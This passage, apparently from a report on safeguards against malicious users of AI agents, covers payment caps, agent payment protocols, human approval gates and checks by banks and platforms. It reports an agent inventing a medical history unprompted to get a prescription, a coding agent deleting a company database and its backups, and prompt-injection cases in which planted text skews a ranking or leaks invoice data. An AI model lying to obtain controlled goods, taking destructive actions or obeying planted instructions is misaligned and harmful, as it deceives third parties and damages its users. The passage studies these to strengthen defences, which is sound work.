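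This check on client work matters because Anthropic can confirm that a firm exists and does security work without knowing whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to a test. A dishonest employee at an approved firm could still direct an agent at someone else's systems, with fewer classifiers to block the attack. Retained records would make that person easier to identify afterwards, but to prevent the attack, someone would have to confirm permission for each target. Anthropic already asks customers who reach Claude through certain cloud providers to run a command that proves the cloud account is theirs. In Case B, a similar proof from the target's owner would establish permission, but the client would have to be involved before every test.

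## Limits on payments and other transactions

Unlike a monitor or a verified-access programme, a transaction limit restricts how much an agent can do regardless of who the user is or what they intend. It does not detect fraud, so it allows fraudulent payments below the limit and blocks genuine ones above it.

### Five kinds of limit

| Kind | Example for a payment agent | What it leaves open by itself |
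|---|---|---|
| Amount per transaction | No payment above $500 | Any number of $500 payments |
| Total per period | No more than $500 a day | The same sum again the next day |
| Number of actions per period | No more than ten payments a day | Ten payments of any size |
| Approved recipients | Payments only to suppliers on a list | Any sum to a supplier on the list |
| Delay before settlement | Money leaves the account after three days | Everything, if nobody looks in the meantime |

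Operators can combine limits on the size and number of payments. An agent allowed to make ten payments a day of up to $500 each can spend at most $5,000 a day.

A daily spending limit that resets at midnight lets an agent spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. A limit on the total over any 24-hour period prevents this. If two payments arrive together, the system must add the first to the total before it checks the second, or both may pass even though their sum exceeds the limit.

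### The loss bound

A cap puts a ceiling on what fraud can cost. If every account has the same cap, then

*L* ≤ *C* × *P* × *N*,

where *L* is the total loss, *C* is the cap per account per period, *P* is the number of periods until someone notices and stops the payments (part of a period counts as a whole one), and *N* is the number of accounts involved.

With a cap of $500 a day, three days until detection and one account, the loss is at most $1,500. With 200 accounts and the same cap, it is at most $300,000. A bank or employer can lower the cap (*C*), and more frequent audits can shorten the time until detection (*P*), but a malicious user can raise the number of accounts (*N*) by opening more. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider checks who may open an account. An organised user could plausibly assemble 200 accounts, since Anthropic has banned a pool of nearly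 5,000 fraudulent Claude accounts, though bank accounts are usually harder to open.

The same multiplication can happen within one account. The payments company Dakota warns in its documentation that if each approved payee has a separate budget, every new payee increases the total the agent can spend. Its software therefore won't allow a payee to be added unless the rule also caps total spending across all payees. Swapping one payee for another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

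If nobody notices the fraud, *P* keeps growing, and $500 a day comes to $182,500 in a year. An expiry date or a maximum number of payments caps the total loss. For example, if an agent may make only 12 monthly payments of up to $100 each, the loss can't exceed $1,200, even if nobody checks the accounts.

A delay before settlement also lowers the maximum loss. If payments take *D* periods to settle and someone can cancel those still pending, the loss is at most *C* × (*P* − *D*) × *N*, or zero if *D* is at least as long as *P*. In the example with one account and discovery at the end of the third day, a one-day delay would reduce the maximum loss from $1,500 to $1,000, and a three-day delay would reduce it to zero. The delay helps only if someone checks the payments before they settle. It also slows every legitimate payment, so an employer might apply it only to the first payment to each new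 recipient.

### Agent payment schemes

Payment companies are building limits of this kind into the systems that let agents buy things. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses "mandates", which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. According to the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase without the user present works like this:

1. The agent drafts the limits. The user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model behind it. The resulting mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent cannot use it.
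2. The agent chooses a purchase, obtains a signed checkout from the merchant, and signs a payment request tied to that checkout.
3. The credential provider, which supplies the user's payment details, compares the request with the limits. The card network does the same where one is involved, and the merchant checks the limits on what the agent may buy.
4. If the payment is within the limits, the credential provider releases a credential that the merchant can charge.

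AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code for every check, so the agent can't get an exception by writing something persuasive. These checks are fully external safeguards, at least against the agent.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the amount of each payment, the total budget, the payees, the dates and how often the agent may pay. Its sample mandate lasts an hour and lets the agent pay one merchant up to $200. The agent uses it for a $199 purchase. The budget is set separately from the limit on each payment, so a mandate that allows payments on demand but has no budget limits each payment but not the total. To enforce a budget, the verifier must track every earlier payment under the mandate.

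The specification defines the amount range in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one party writes 20,000 to mean $200 and another reads it as $20,000, the cap is 100 times too high.

Other schemes attach limits to a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that works only under set conditions. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry time. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the request for such a token also names the merchant. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to the transaction total. This prevents the seller from charging more than the agreed price, but the agent can still agree to a high price or create another token for the next purchase.

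The card networks have similar plans. Mastercard offers "agentic tokens" with programmable controls on each transaction. In Visa's scheme, the data that an agent's software submits include a threshold for declining a payment and an end time, according to Bank of America. The customer sets the threshold, as in a sample request for running shoes in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* that includes the sentence "My purchase limit is $150".

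**Blockchain payments.** Limits are harder to enforce when an agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a card issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry before money moves. On a public blockchain, only the token's own program can do this, but it has no information about the mandate and checks only the details that the user's wallet signed.

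Those details cover different things depending on the type of authorisation. An unlimited approval does not restrict the amount or the final recipient. An approval for an exact sum caps the total, but it has no expiry date and lets the approved spender choose where the money goes. It also allows two payments of five tokens where the user meant one payment of ten. The type that Coinbase's x402 protocol normally uses fixes the payee, the amount and the expiry, but the token's program does not check which order the payment is for. The researchers tested 12 arrangements in 31,800 trials on local copies of deployed programs, and every result matched their analysis.

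Of the 26,653 real authorisations examined in the study, 98.7% had gone through a route that anyone holding the signature could use. A thief who submits an ordinary x402 authorisation still cannot change the payee or the amount, which limits the possible loss. However, the study assumes an honest payer, and a malicious user with the wallet's key can sign a larger payment.

| Scheme | Main limits | Who sets them | Who checks them |
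|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | Amount, budget, payee, frequency, dates | User | Credential provider and card network |
| Stripe token | Amount, seller, expiry | Agent | Payment processor |
| Visa purchase instruction | Amount, end time | User | Card network |
| x402 authorisation | Amount, payee, expiry | User's wallet, from the merchant's terms | Token's program |

In these schemes, the user or software acting for the user sets the cap, because the schemes are meant to stop an agent from exceeding what the user wants. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls the user "the ultimate authority". The cap does not bind the user, who can sign a second mandate with a new budget as easily as the first. Each new mandate therefore raises the maximum loss, just as each new account does.

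AP2 could still restrain a malicious employee if someone else supplied the signature. For example, an employer could give the signing key to its finance department, so that the employee could instruct the agent but not increase its budget. Separate parties would also have to carry out the checks, because AP2 allows one organisation to fill all five of its roles.

The standards are still changing. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys, set up a payments working group to develop AP2 and Mastercard's related framework, Verifiable Intent, as Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for the companies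 involved in a payment to learn what the consumer authorised. This should help settle disputes over an agent's mistakes, but it would not flag a malicious user, because the purchase would match what that user authorised.

### The market access rule and Knight Capital

Share trading has an older example of a limit that the user does not control. In the United States, customers trade on stock exchanges through brokers, and trading software can send orders faster than a person could review them. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), makes the broker responsible for stopping orders that exceed set limits before they reach the exchange.

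The Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also reject orders whose price, size or duplication suggests an error, whether in one order or over a short period. The controls must remain under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but not the financial limits.

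The rule was already in force on August 1, 2012, when the trading system of Knight Capital, a large US broker, malfunctioned. According to the SEC, the system sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes it made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

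The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have caught very few of them. A limit on the total would have worked much better. If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they grew by almost $150 million a minute, so a $100 million limit would have halted the orders within the first minute.

Knight had a tool for monitoring risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that it was not linked to order entry, so passing a threshold did not stop trading. A threshold that only alerts people depends on how quickly they react, and the 45 minutes it took at Knight was far too slow.

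The gap between trade and settlement did not help the firm either. The same volume of regulations allowed up to three business days for settlement, which gave the parties time to pay and deliver the shares but no right to cancel the trade. A delay limits losses only when someone has the power to reverse the transaction before the delay ends.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight is a single case, and an accident, so we cannot estimate from it how much such limits usually save, but it shows how much an automated system can lose when nothing stops it. An order limit would have worked the same way against a trader who intended the losses, provided the trader could not raise the limit.

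Firms that are legally required to set limits don't always set sensible ones. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms with unreasonable thresholds and daily limits, and others that let an exchange set their thresholds without their input.

### Messages, posts and deletions

The loss bound applies to anything a platform or operator can count. If a messaging service allows each account 50 messages a day, 200 accounts can send at most 30,000 in three days. A scammer would need about 3,400 accounts on this service to match the fake dating apps' 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

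A limit has to count something that increases with the harm. One message can go to a thousand people, so a messaging service should count recipients. One command can erase a whole database, so a limit on deletions should count files or records. Posts are the hardest case because one post may reach ten people or ten million.

Deletions can also be delayed, like the settlement of a payment. A system can hide a deleted file at once but keep it for 30 days before destroying it. This protects against a malicious user only if the user cannot shorten the period or purge the hidden files. A system can also delay sending a message, but nobody can reverse the disclosure once someone has read it.

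Each of these limits caps total harm at *h* × *q*, where *q* is the number of units allowed, such as dollars or messages, and *h* is the most harm one unit can do. This works well for stolen money, because each stolen dollar costs the victim a dollar. For other actions, *h* can be so large that limiting *q* achieves little. One message can contain a trade secret or a death threat, and one deleted log can hide a break-in. A spending cap also doesn't limit how dangerous a purchase is, as with the materials that agents bought in the phone study.

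A framework related to AP2 has a similar gap. The project's description, Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, separates limits that machines can enforce, such as amount and payee, from descriptive details, such as a product's name, brand and colour. Whether an item is dangerous depends on the descriptive details, so the shop has to judge that.

### The sham supplier and the self-run agent

In **Case A**, suppose the sham supplier is on the approved list, perhaps because someone in purchasing made a mistake or is part of the fraud. The permissions policy no longer blocks payments to it. The employer also limits payments to $10,000 a day in total and $3,000 for any supplier in its first month.

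The $2,500 invoice passes both limits, but the sham supplier can receive no more than $3,000 that month. With only the daily total, the loss could reach $220,000 over 22 working days, though the company's real suppliers would then go unpaid and might well complain. If the employee gets four sham suppliers onto the list, together they can receive $12,000 that month, so the employer also needs a combined limit for all new suppliers. The employer has to confirm that a supplier is real before its first-month limit ends.

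Limits also help with the crooked consultant, whom permissions could not stop. The employer still can't identify the false charges, but a $20,000 project budget keeps their total below that amount.

The employee must not be able to change any of these limits. The bank is a good place to enforce the limit on total payments because it also counts payments made without the agent. A low cap will block some large but genuine invoices, so the usual approach is to require a person's approval for payments above the cap instead of forbidding them.

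In **Case C**, the user sets any limit in the harness, so only counterparties' limits count. A cap on the scammer's card restricts the scammer's spending, but most of the harm comes from money leaving the victims' own accounts. *C* is therefore the limit on a victim's transfers, and *N* is the number of victims who pay. If each victim's bank allows $500 a day to a new recipient and each victim recognises the scam after one day, 200 victims lose at most $100,000. A messaging limit can reduce how many people the scammer contacts, but only if the service can detect that many accounts belong to the same person.

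A shop can limit how much of a regulated good each customer buys. This helps when the danger grows with the quantity and the shop can recognise a returning customer who uses a new name. It offers little protection when a small amount is enough to do harm, or when the user buys each ingredient from a different seller.

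## Human approval for irreversible actions

An approval gate holds an action until a designated person agrees to it. An employer can use one for payments above a cap instead of blocking them all. The software that carries out the action must enforce the gate, because a compliant agent cannot be relied on to wait.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation before an agent takes high-stakes or irreversible actions, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends it for steps that are ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that many agents instead typically ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result, which is too late to stop an irreversible action.

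### When an action is irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody who wants to undo its harm can do so in time and without unacceptable expense or effort. This depends on the kind of harm and on who can reverse it, so the action's name alone is not enough to tell whether it is irreversible.

| Action | What someone can still do | When the harm becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Sent e-mail | Send a correction | For a wrong date, when the recipient acts on it; for a confidential fact, when the recipient reads it |
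| Deleted file with a backup | Restore the copy | When the last copy is gone, or the file is needed before anyone can restore it |
| Bank transfer within its recall period | Ask for the money back | When the recipient has moved the money out of reach |
| Published secret | Replace a leaked password | For a password, when someone misuses it; for a medical diagnosis, as soon as someone reads it |

The payer's bank can cancel a payment that is still pending. After the money has arrived, the bank can try to recall it, but getting it back may depend on the recipient's cooperation.

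Backups also do not guarantee that a deletion can be undone. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command wiped the backups stored with it. The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but restored it within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too.

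If the user is malicious, whether an action is reversible also depends on who can restore what was lost. When the employee who ordered a deletion has the only backup, the employer should treat the deletion as irreversible.

### The user, a colleague or an outside professional

Most approval prompts go to the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this makes one person both the user and the overseer. The arrangement suits an honest user, who can catch an agent's mistakes, but it gives no protection against a malicious one:

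1. A gate prevents harm only if the approver refuses.
2. An approver who refuses because of the harm must recognise it and not want it.
3. A malicious user recognises the harm and wants it.
4. The user therefore approves, and the harmful action goes ahead as it would have without the gate.

Let *d* be the probability that the approver recognises a harmful action, and *r* the probability that an approver who recognises it refuses. The approval gate then blocks a harmful action with probability *d* × *r*. If the approver is a malicious user, *d* is 1 and *r* is 0, so the product is 0. A clearer approval prompt can't help in that case, because it can only raise *d*.

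Suppose a colleague of the user recognises 60% of harmful actions and refuses 90% of those. In this invented example, the approval gate blocks 54% of harmful actions. To block them, the colleague must have different interests from the user and enough information to recognise the harm. An honest colleague who knows only what the user has told them may approve nearly everything.

The third possible approver is a professional outside the organisation, such as a pharmacist, a notary or an auditor. Professional duties and the risk of losing a licence give this person reasons to refuse, but they may know even less about the user than a colleague does. For example, the online doctor whom a phone agent deceived was independent but did not know the facts.

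Asking the user to approve an irreversible action still gives careless users a chance to catch mistakes. It also creates a record that a malicious employee knowingly ordered the action, which may deter some people but not those willing to risk being caught.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that approval fatigue, the habit of approving without much attention, appeared within weeks. The company's first remedy was a sandbox, which cut prompts by 84%.

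The 93% approval rate means that users seldom refuse, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions they let through. If ten of 1,000 prompts were for harmful actions, a careful user might refuse all ten, along with 60 harmless actions they didn't want. A careless user might approve all ten and refuse 70 harmless actions. Both would have an approval rate of 93%. To measure how well users protect themselves, Anthropic would need to know which actions were harmful.

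Most of what a coding agent proposes is probably fine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. Better evidence of fatigue would be the same people refusing fewer bad actions as the prompts accumulate. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. A tool that learns from past approvals which requests to stop asking about could permanently allow actions that a user approved out of fatigue.

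Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; a few involved both. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to damage.

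Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small and reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions. Letting the agent act and interrupting it when something looks wrong may be a sensible way to supervise work that people can correct afterwards, but it is a poor way to supervise a bank transfer, which may be complete before anyone notices a problem.

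Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. The analogy is limited because the doctor chose the drug and may have good reason to continue. As with the 93%, the override rate alone does not show how many decisions were wrong.

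### How many harmful actions people catch

Experiments can directly measure how often people approve bad actions, because the researchers decide which actions are bad. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time.

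That figure somewhat overstates the failures. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many may have welcomed. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32%. Even so, about a third of these participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

People notice less when nothing draws their attention to a particular action. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants completed realistic tasks with agents compromised by an attacker. In one task, a hidden note in a CV manipulated the agent's ranking of job candidates. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Only 8.6% noticed when a general warning had appeared at the start, 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every answer, and 25.0% when an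 alert interrupted suspicious output. People with advanced technical expertise did slightly worse than others in all three groups. These small gaps are weak evidence that expertise hurts, but they don't suggest that experts will catch what others miss.

Reviewers are also poor judges of their own success. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the supplied checks did not reveal the fault, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on a task was a better guide to success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

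Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had involved an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the obvious failure and the hidden fault. The samples are small, but the drop is worrying for anyone who has to spot a rare fraud among hundreds of honest payments.

### What makes an approval informative

None of these experiments asked an independent person to judge a request from a malicious user. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because its reviewers compared actions with a rule that the attacker could not change. In one scenario, an agent may send an outside auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads it to copy raw invoice data into a file, and it then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient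 and the tool are both permitted, so only someone who knows what the file contains can see the violation.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The researchers split them into four groups, which saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
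| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around a plain statement of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. Adding a plain statement of the requested action's effect seemed to help further, but with 20 people in each group that gain is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 3.8-point worsening to a 19.7-point improvement. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests both with and without the statement.

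In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a separate recorder logs what the agent did, and the statement of the effect links to those records as evidence that does not come from the agent. The experiment did not test this feature by itself, but the case for it is strong when the user is malicious, because a compliant agent will describe a fraudulent payment in whatever words its user chooses.

A better display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 12 people of a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's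 process had seemed reasonable. Someone approving payments could similarly accept a wrong one because the invoice looks tidy.

Careful review takes time, so it helps to keep the number of approval requests low. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals take 55 minutes. A system can send fewer requests by letting fixed rules handle clear cases. When the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues automatically blocked actions that broke the rule or that it could not assess, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and the harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. The researchers suggest sending the actions the monitor cannot assess to a person instead of blocking them.

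Reducing the number of prompts is not enough. One group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, yet the group allowed more of the unrequested actions than the people who judged every action. Most of the group's rules were set to "ask", and participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were then asked about.

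Even a good approver makes mistakes, so an action should remain reversible for a while after approval where possible. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts make clear whether an action can be undone. Approvers can then save their closest attention for actions that can't be. The person who can cancel an action should be someone other than the user, and the reversal period has to cover every route to the action, as Railway learned.

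### Dual control in finance

Dual control requires two people for a sensitive action. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a safe-deposit box that needs two keys. Banks apply dual control to large payments, but it doesn't always work, and one failure was expensive.

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent them almost $900 million, mostly its own money. Three people had to approve the payment. According to the US court decision *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), all three believed that the settings on the payment screen would keep the loan's principal inside the bank. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Citibank sued to recover it, lost in that court, and won only on appeal in 2022.

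This was a single accident with no AI agent and no dishonest employee, so it is only an analogy and gives no failure rate for dual control. It is still a reason for caution about relying on more approvers. Three people who each independently had a 54% chance of stopping a bad payment would together stop about 90% of such payments. But people who read the same misleading screen are not independent, so a third reader may add almost nothing.

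### A second approver for the sham supplier

Suppose again that the sham supplier in **Case A** is on the approved list, this time by mistake. The employer requires a second person to approve the first payment to any new supplier. The employee asks the agent to pay $2,500, and the payment system holds the money.

On the employee's instructions, the agent sends the approver a misleading summary: "Routine payment for office equipment, checked against the order." If the approver sees nothing else, they have no reason to refuse, so *d* is close to zero even though their interests differ from the employee's.

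The payment system could instead write the statement from the company's own records: "This pays $2,500 to a supplier added last week. It is the first payment to that supplier, and no delivery is on record. Nobody can cancel it after Thursday." The approver asks the office that supposedly ordered the equipment, learns that it ordered nothing, and rejects the payment.

This works only if the employee cannot write to those records. If the employee can enter a false delivery, the system will show it to the approver, who may trust it more because it comes from the system. The approver should therefore confirm at least one important fact with a source outside the employee's control, which rules out calling the telephone number on the invoice.

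The approval must also apply to the exact account and amount. If either changes afterwards, the system must require new approval. Otherwise, the employee could get approval for one payment and make another.

If the approver colludes in the fraud, *r* falls to zero and the second approval adds no protection beyond the employee's own. This happens in the crooked consultant's scheme, because the manager who confirms the work shares in the proceeds. To stop the payment, a different approver would have to review it, with evidence of the work other than the manager's word.

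Experiments by Köbis et al. give some reason to expect that many coworkers would not join in, since people mostly did not obey instructions to cheat fully. But those participants were strangers playing for cents, and a friend at work who stands to gain thousands of dollars may behave differently.

The employer can make collusion harder by having the system choose the approver, so that the employee cannot go to the same friend each time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to keep them attentive, and rotation would also make collusion harder. The approvers all have to know enough to judge the payment, which may be difficult to arrange in a small company. If only two people understand the accounts and both are dishonest, the employer needs an outside auditor.

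In **Case B**, the attacker is the customer who runs the harness, so any approval prompt would go to them. In **Case C**, the user has no colleague or employer to answer to, so the only independent approvers are outsiders whose agreement the user needs, such as a doctor who must sign a prescription.

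## Checks by banks, shops and platforms the agent deals with

In Case C, the user controls only their own device. The platforms, sellers and payment providers the agent deals with run the remaining checks on their own systems.

### Self-run agents and open weights

A developer's classifiers and monitors run in the service that hosts the model, so they do not cover someone who runs downloaded weights elsewhere. An operator's permissions and sandboxes run in the harness, which the user controls in Case C because the user is also the operator.

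In the phone study, Sun and colleagues tested two defences that depend on a provider who serves the model and wants to prevent misuse. The first is a detector that checks the user's instruction for harm before the agent starts. Running on a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, it caught all 144 misuse tasks and wrongly flagged 11.1% of 144 harmless ones. The second adjusts a model's internal activity, and it raised the refusal rates of two small open models from zero to roughly 60%. Someone who runs the weights themselves can leave out both defences, which the paper describes as an open problem.

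Rules for developers, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, are similarly limited because a provider cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies of its model.

Self-run agents use less capable models than the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the top open-weight models had trailed the top closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of many benchmarks, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide to unfamiliar tasks, because a model can do well on a public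 test by training on its questions.

All these estimates are under a year. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's commercial models so successful. The safeguards on a new hosted model may therefore delay the most demanding misuse by several months, until someone can run a comparable model without them. They do not delay scam messages, which the small open models in the phone study could already send.

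### What each check can see

| Check | What the counterparty sees | Whether it matters that an agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Documents, a face, a phone number or a bank account | Little, if the user opened the account in person |
| Fraud scoring | Amount, recipient, device and account history | Sometimes, because an honest agent can look suspicious |
| Sale restrictions | Product, quantity, and the buyer's age, licence or prescription | Only if the agent can supply the proof |
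| Rate limits | Number of actions per account | Not to the count, but an agent reaches the limit with less effort |
| Detection of automated use | Signs that software is operating the account | Entirely |

**Identity verification** usually happens when someone opens an account. The agent then acts under its user's verified name, and the platform has no reason to object. The check deters some people by making them easier to trace, but it doesn't cover what they do afterwards. It also fails if the name belongs to someone else, as with the criminal group that used automation to pass identity checks and stockpiled the accounts.

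A shop or bank can instead ask for a password or a face scan at every payment. A malicious user will provide it, so the check does not stop any single purchase. But the user must be present each time, which removes much of the benefit of an agent. The buyers in the phone study avoided this by using password-free payment.

**Fraud scoring** estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent by comparing it with the account's history and with known frauds. Banks built it largely to catch thieves using other people's accounts. A user in Case C who buys regulated goods with their own money is the genuine account holder, so the bank may have nothing to detect. An agent making a legitimate purchase at 4 a.m. from a data centre could easily be rated a higher fraud risk than that user.

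Fraud scoring is more useful against the scam messages, because the victims' payments have to go to an account. A bank may notice that a new account is receiving transfers from dozens of strangers and sending the money straight on. The victims make those transfers themselves, so this check works the same way whether an agent or a person wrote to them. In Case A, some banks would check that the name on the invoice matches the name on the account. The sham supplier would pass, since it exists on paper and can hold an account in its own name.

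**Sale restrictions** require the buyer to meet a condition, such as being over a minimum age or holding a licence. Their strength depends on what proof the seller requires. An agent can tick a box declaring that the buyer is over 18, but it cannot pass a courier's identity check at the door.

**Rate limits** cap what one account can do, as with the messaging limits discussed earlier. Many platforms could once rely partly on tedium to limit how much people did, but agents can keep going. At the speeds measured in the phone study, a person working for eight hours would finish about 370 tasks, while the fastest agent in the physical-phone test could finish nearly 1,500 in a day by running around the clock. Most of that fourfold difference comes from the agent's longer running time. A platform that set a limit of 1,000 actions a day because hardly anyone would reach it by hand may now need a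 lower one.

The break-in in Case B involves no counterparty except the victim, so the victim cannot rely on a bank or shop to stop it. The victim's login system will check credentials and may limit failed attempts.

### The online doctor

When a product requires a prescription, a trained person must approve the sale. In one of the phone study's purchases, the user asked Claude Opus 4.8 to buy products, one of which the shop would sell only on prescription. The model invented a medical history without being asked to lie, an online doctor issued the prescription, and the order and payment went through. Sun and colleagues believe this is the first documented case of an AI agent obtaining controlled materials of this kind.

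A doctor can judge whether a medicine suits the condition a patient describes, but needs an examination, a test result or a record from another clinic to find out whether the patient has that condition. No consultation can establish what the buyer will do with the medicine at home. It would therefore be unfair to call the doctor in this case careless. In the terms used for approval gates, the doctor would very probably have refused on learning the truth (*r* was high), but had little chance of learning it (*d* was low).

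The later checks added no evidence about the buyer's health. The shop required a prescription and received a genuine one, and the payment app charged an account that had the money. Three parties approved the purchase, but only the agent had described the buyer's health. Citibank's approval process had the same weakness, because all three approvers relied on one misleading screen.

A person could have told the same lie, so the episode does not reveal a new weakness in online medicine. But the agent spared the user the effort of inventing and typing a false story, and perhaps some of the guilt. Köbis and colleagues found that people ask for far more cheating when they can do so implicitly. An agent could also make many such requests.

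The remedy is evidence that does not pass through the buyer's phone. A shared record of prescriptions would reveal a buyer who keeps presenting new conditions to new doctors. A video call would confirm that a patient exists, though not that the patient is ill. An in-person examination would be stronger evidence, but most of the burden would fall on the many people who use online doctors because they cannot easily reach a clinic.

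### Agents on phone apps

A platform that wants to treat agents differently from people first has to tell them apart. Websites have had some success with this because software that controls a browser usually leaves traces, such as a setting that marks the browser as automated, or unusual results when the site's code examines the browser.

An agent that operates a phone app sends it taps and swipes as a finger would, without going through a browser, so it leaves none of those traces. Sun and colleagues conclude that automation on mobile apps is substantially harder to detect. They base this on earlier research and did not test any app's defences, so their conclusion concerns which signals are missing, not how often apps detect agents.

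Apps also tend to offer more functions than websites. The web version of Douyin, the Chinese video platform, has no direct messaging or livestream interaction, and RedNote, a social network, does not offer ordinary accounts direct messages on the web. Keeping sensitive functions off the web was a reasonable precaution when automation mostly ran in browsers. But phone agents can operate apps, where detection is weakest and where the functions most useful to scammers are available.

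The platform can still see from its own records how old an account is, how many strangers it writes to, how often they block it, and whether many accounts send similar text. These signals concern conduct, so they apply equally to a person, an agent or a group of paid workers. Judging conduct is arguably a better way to stop scams than detecting agents, because a platform that perfectly excluded agents would still have human scammers and would have removed many harmless agents.

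### DNA synthesis screening

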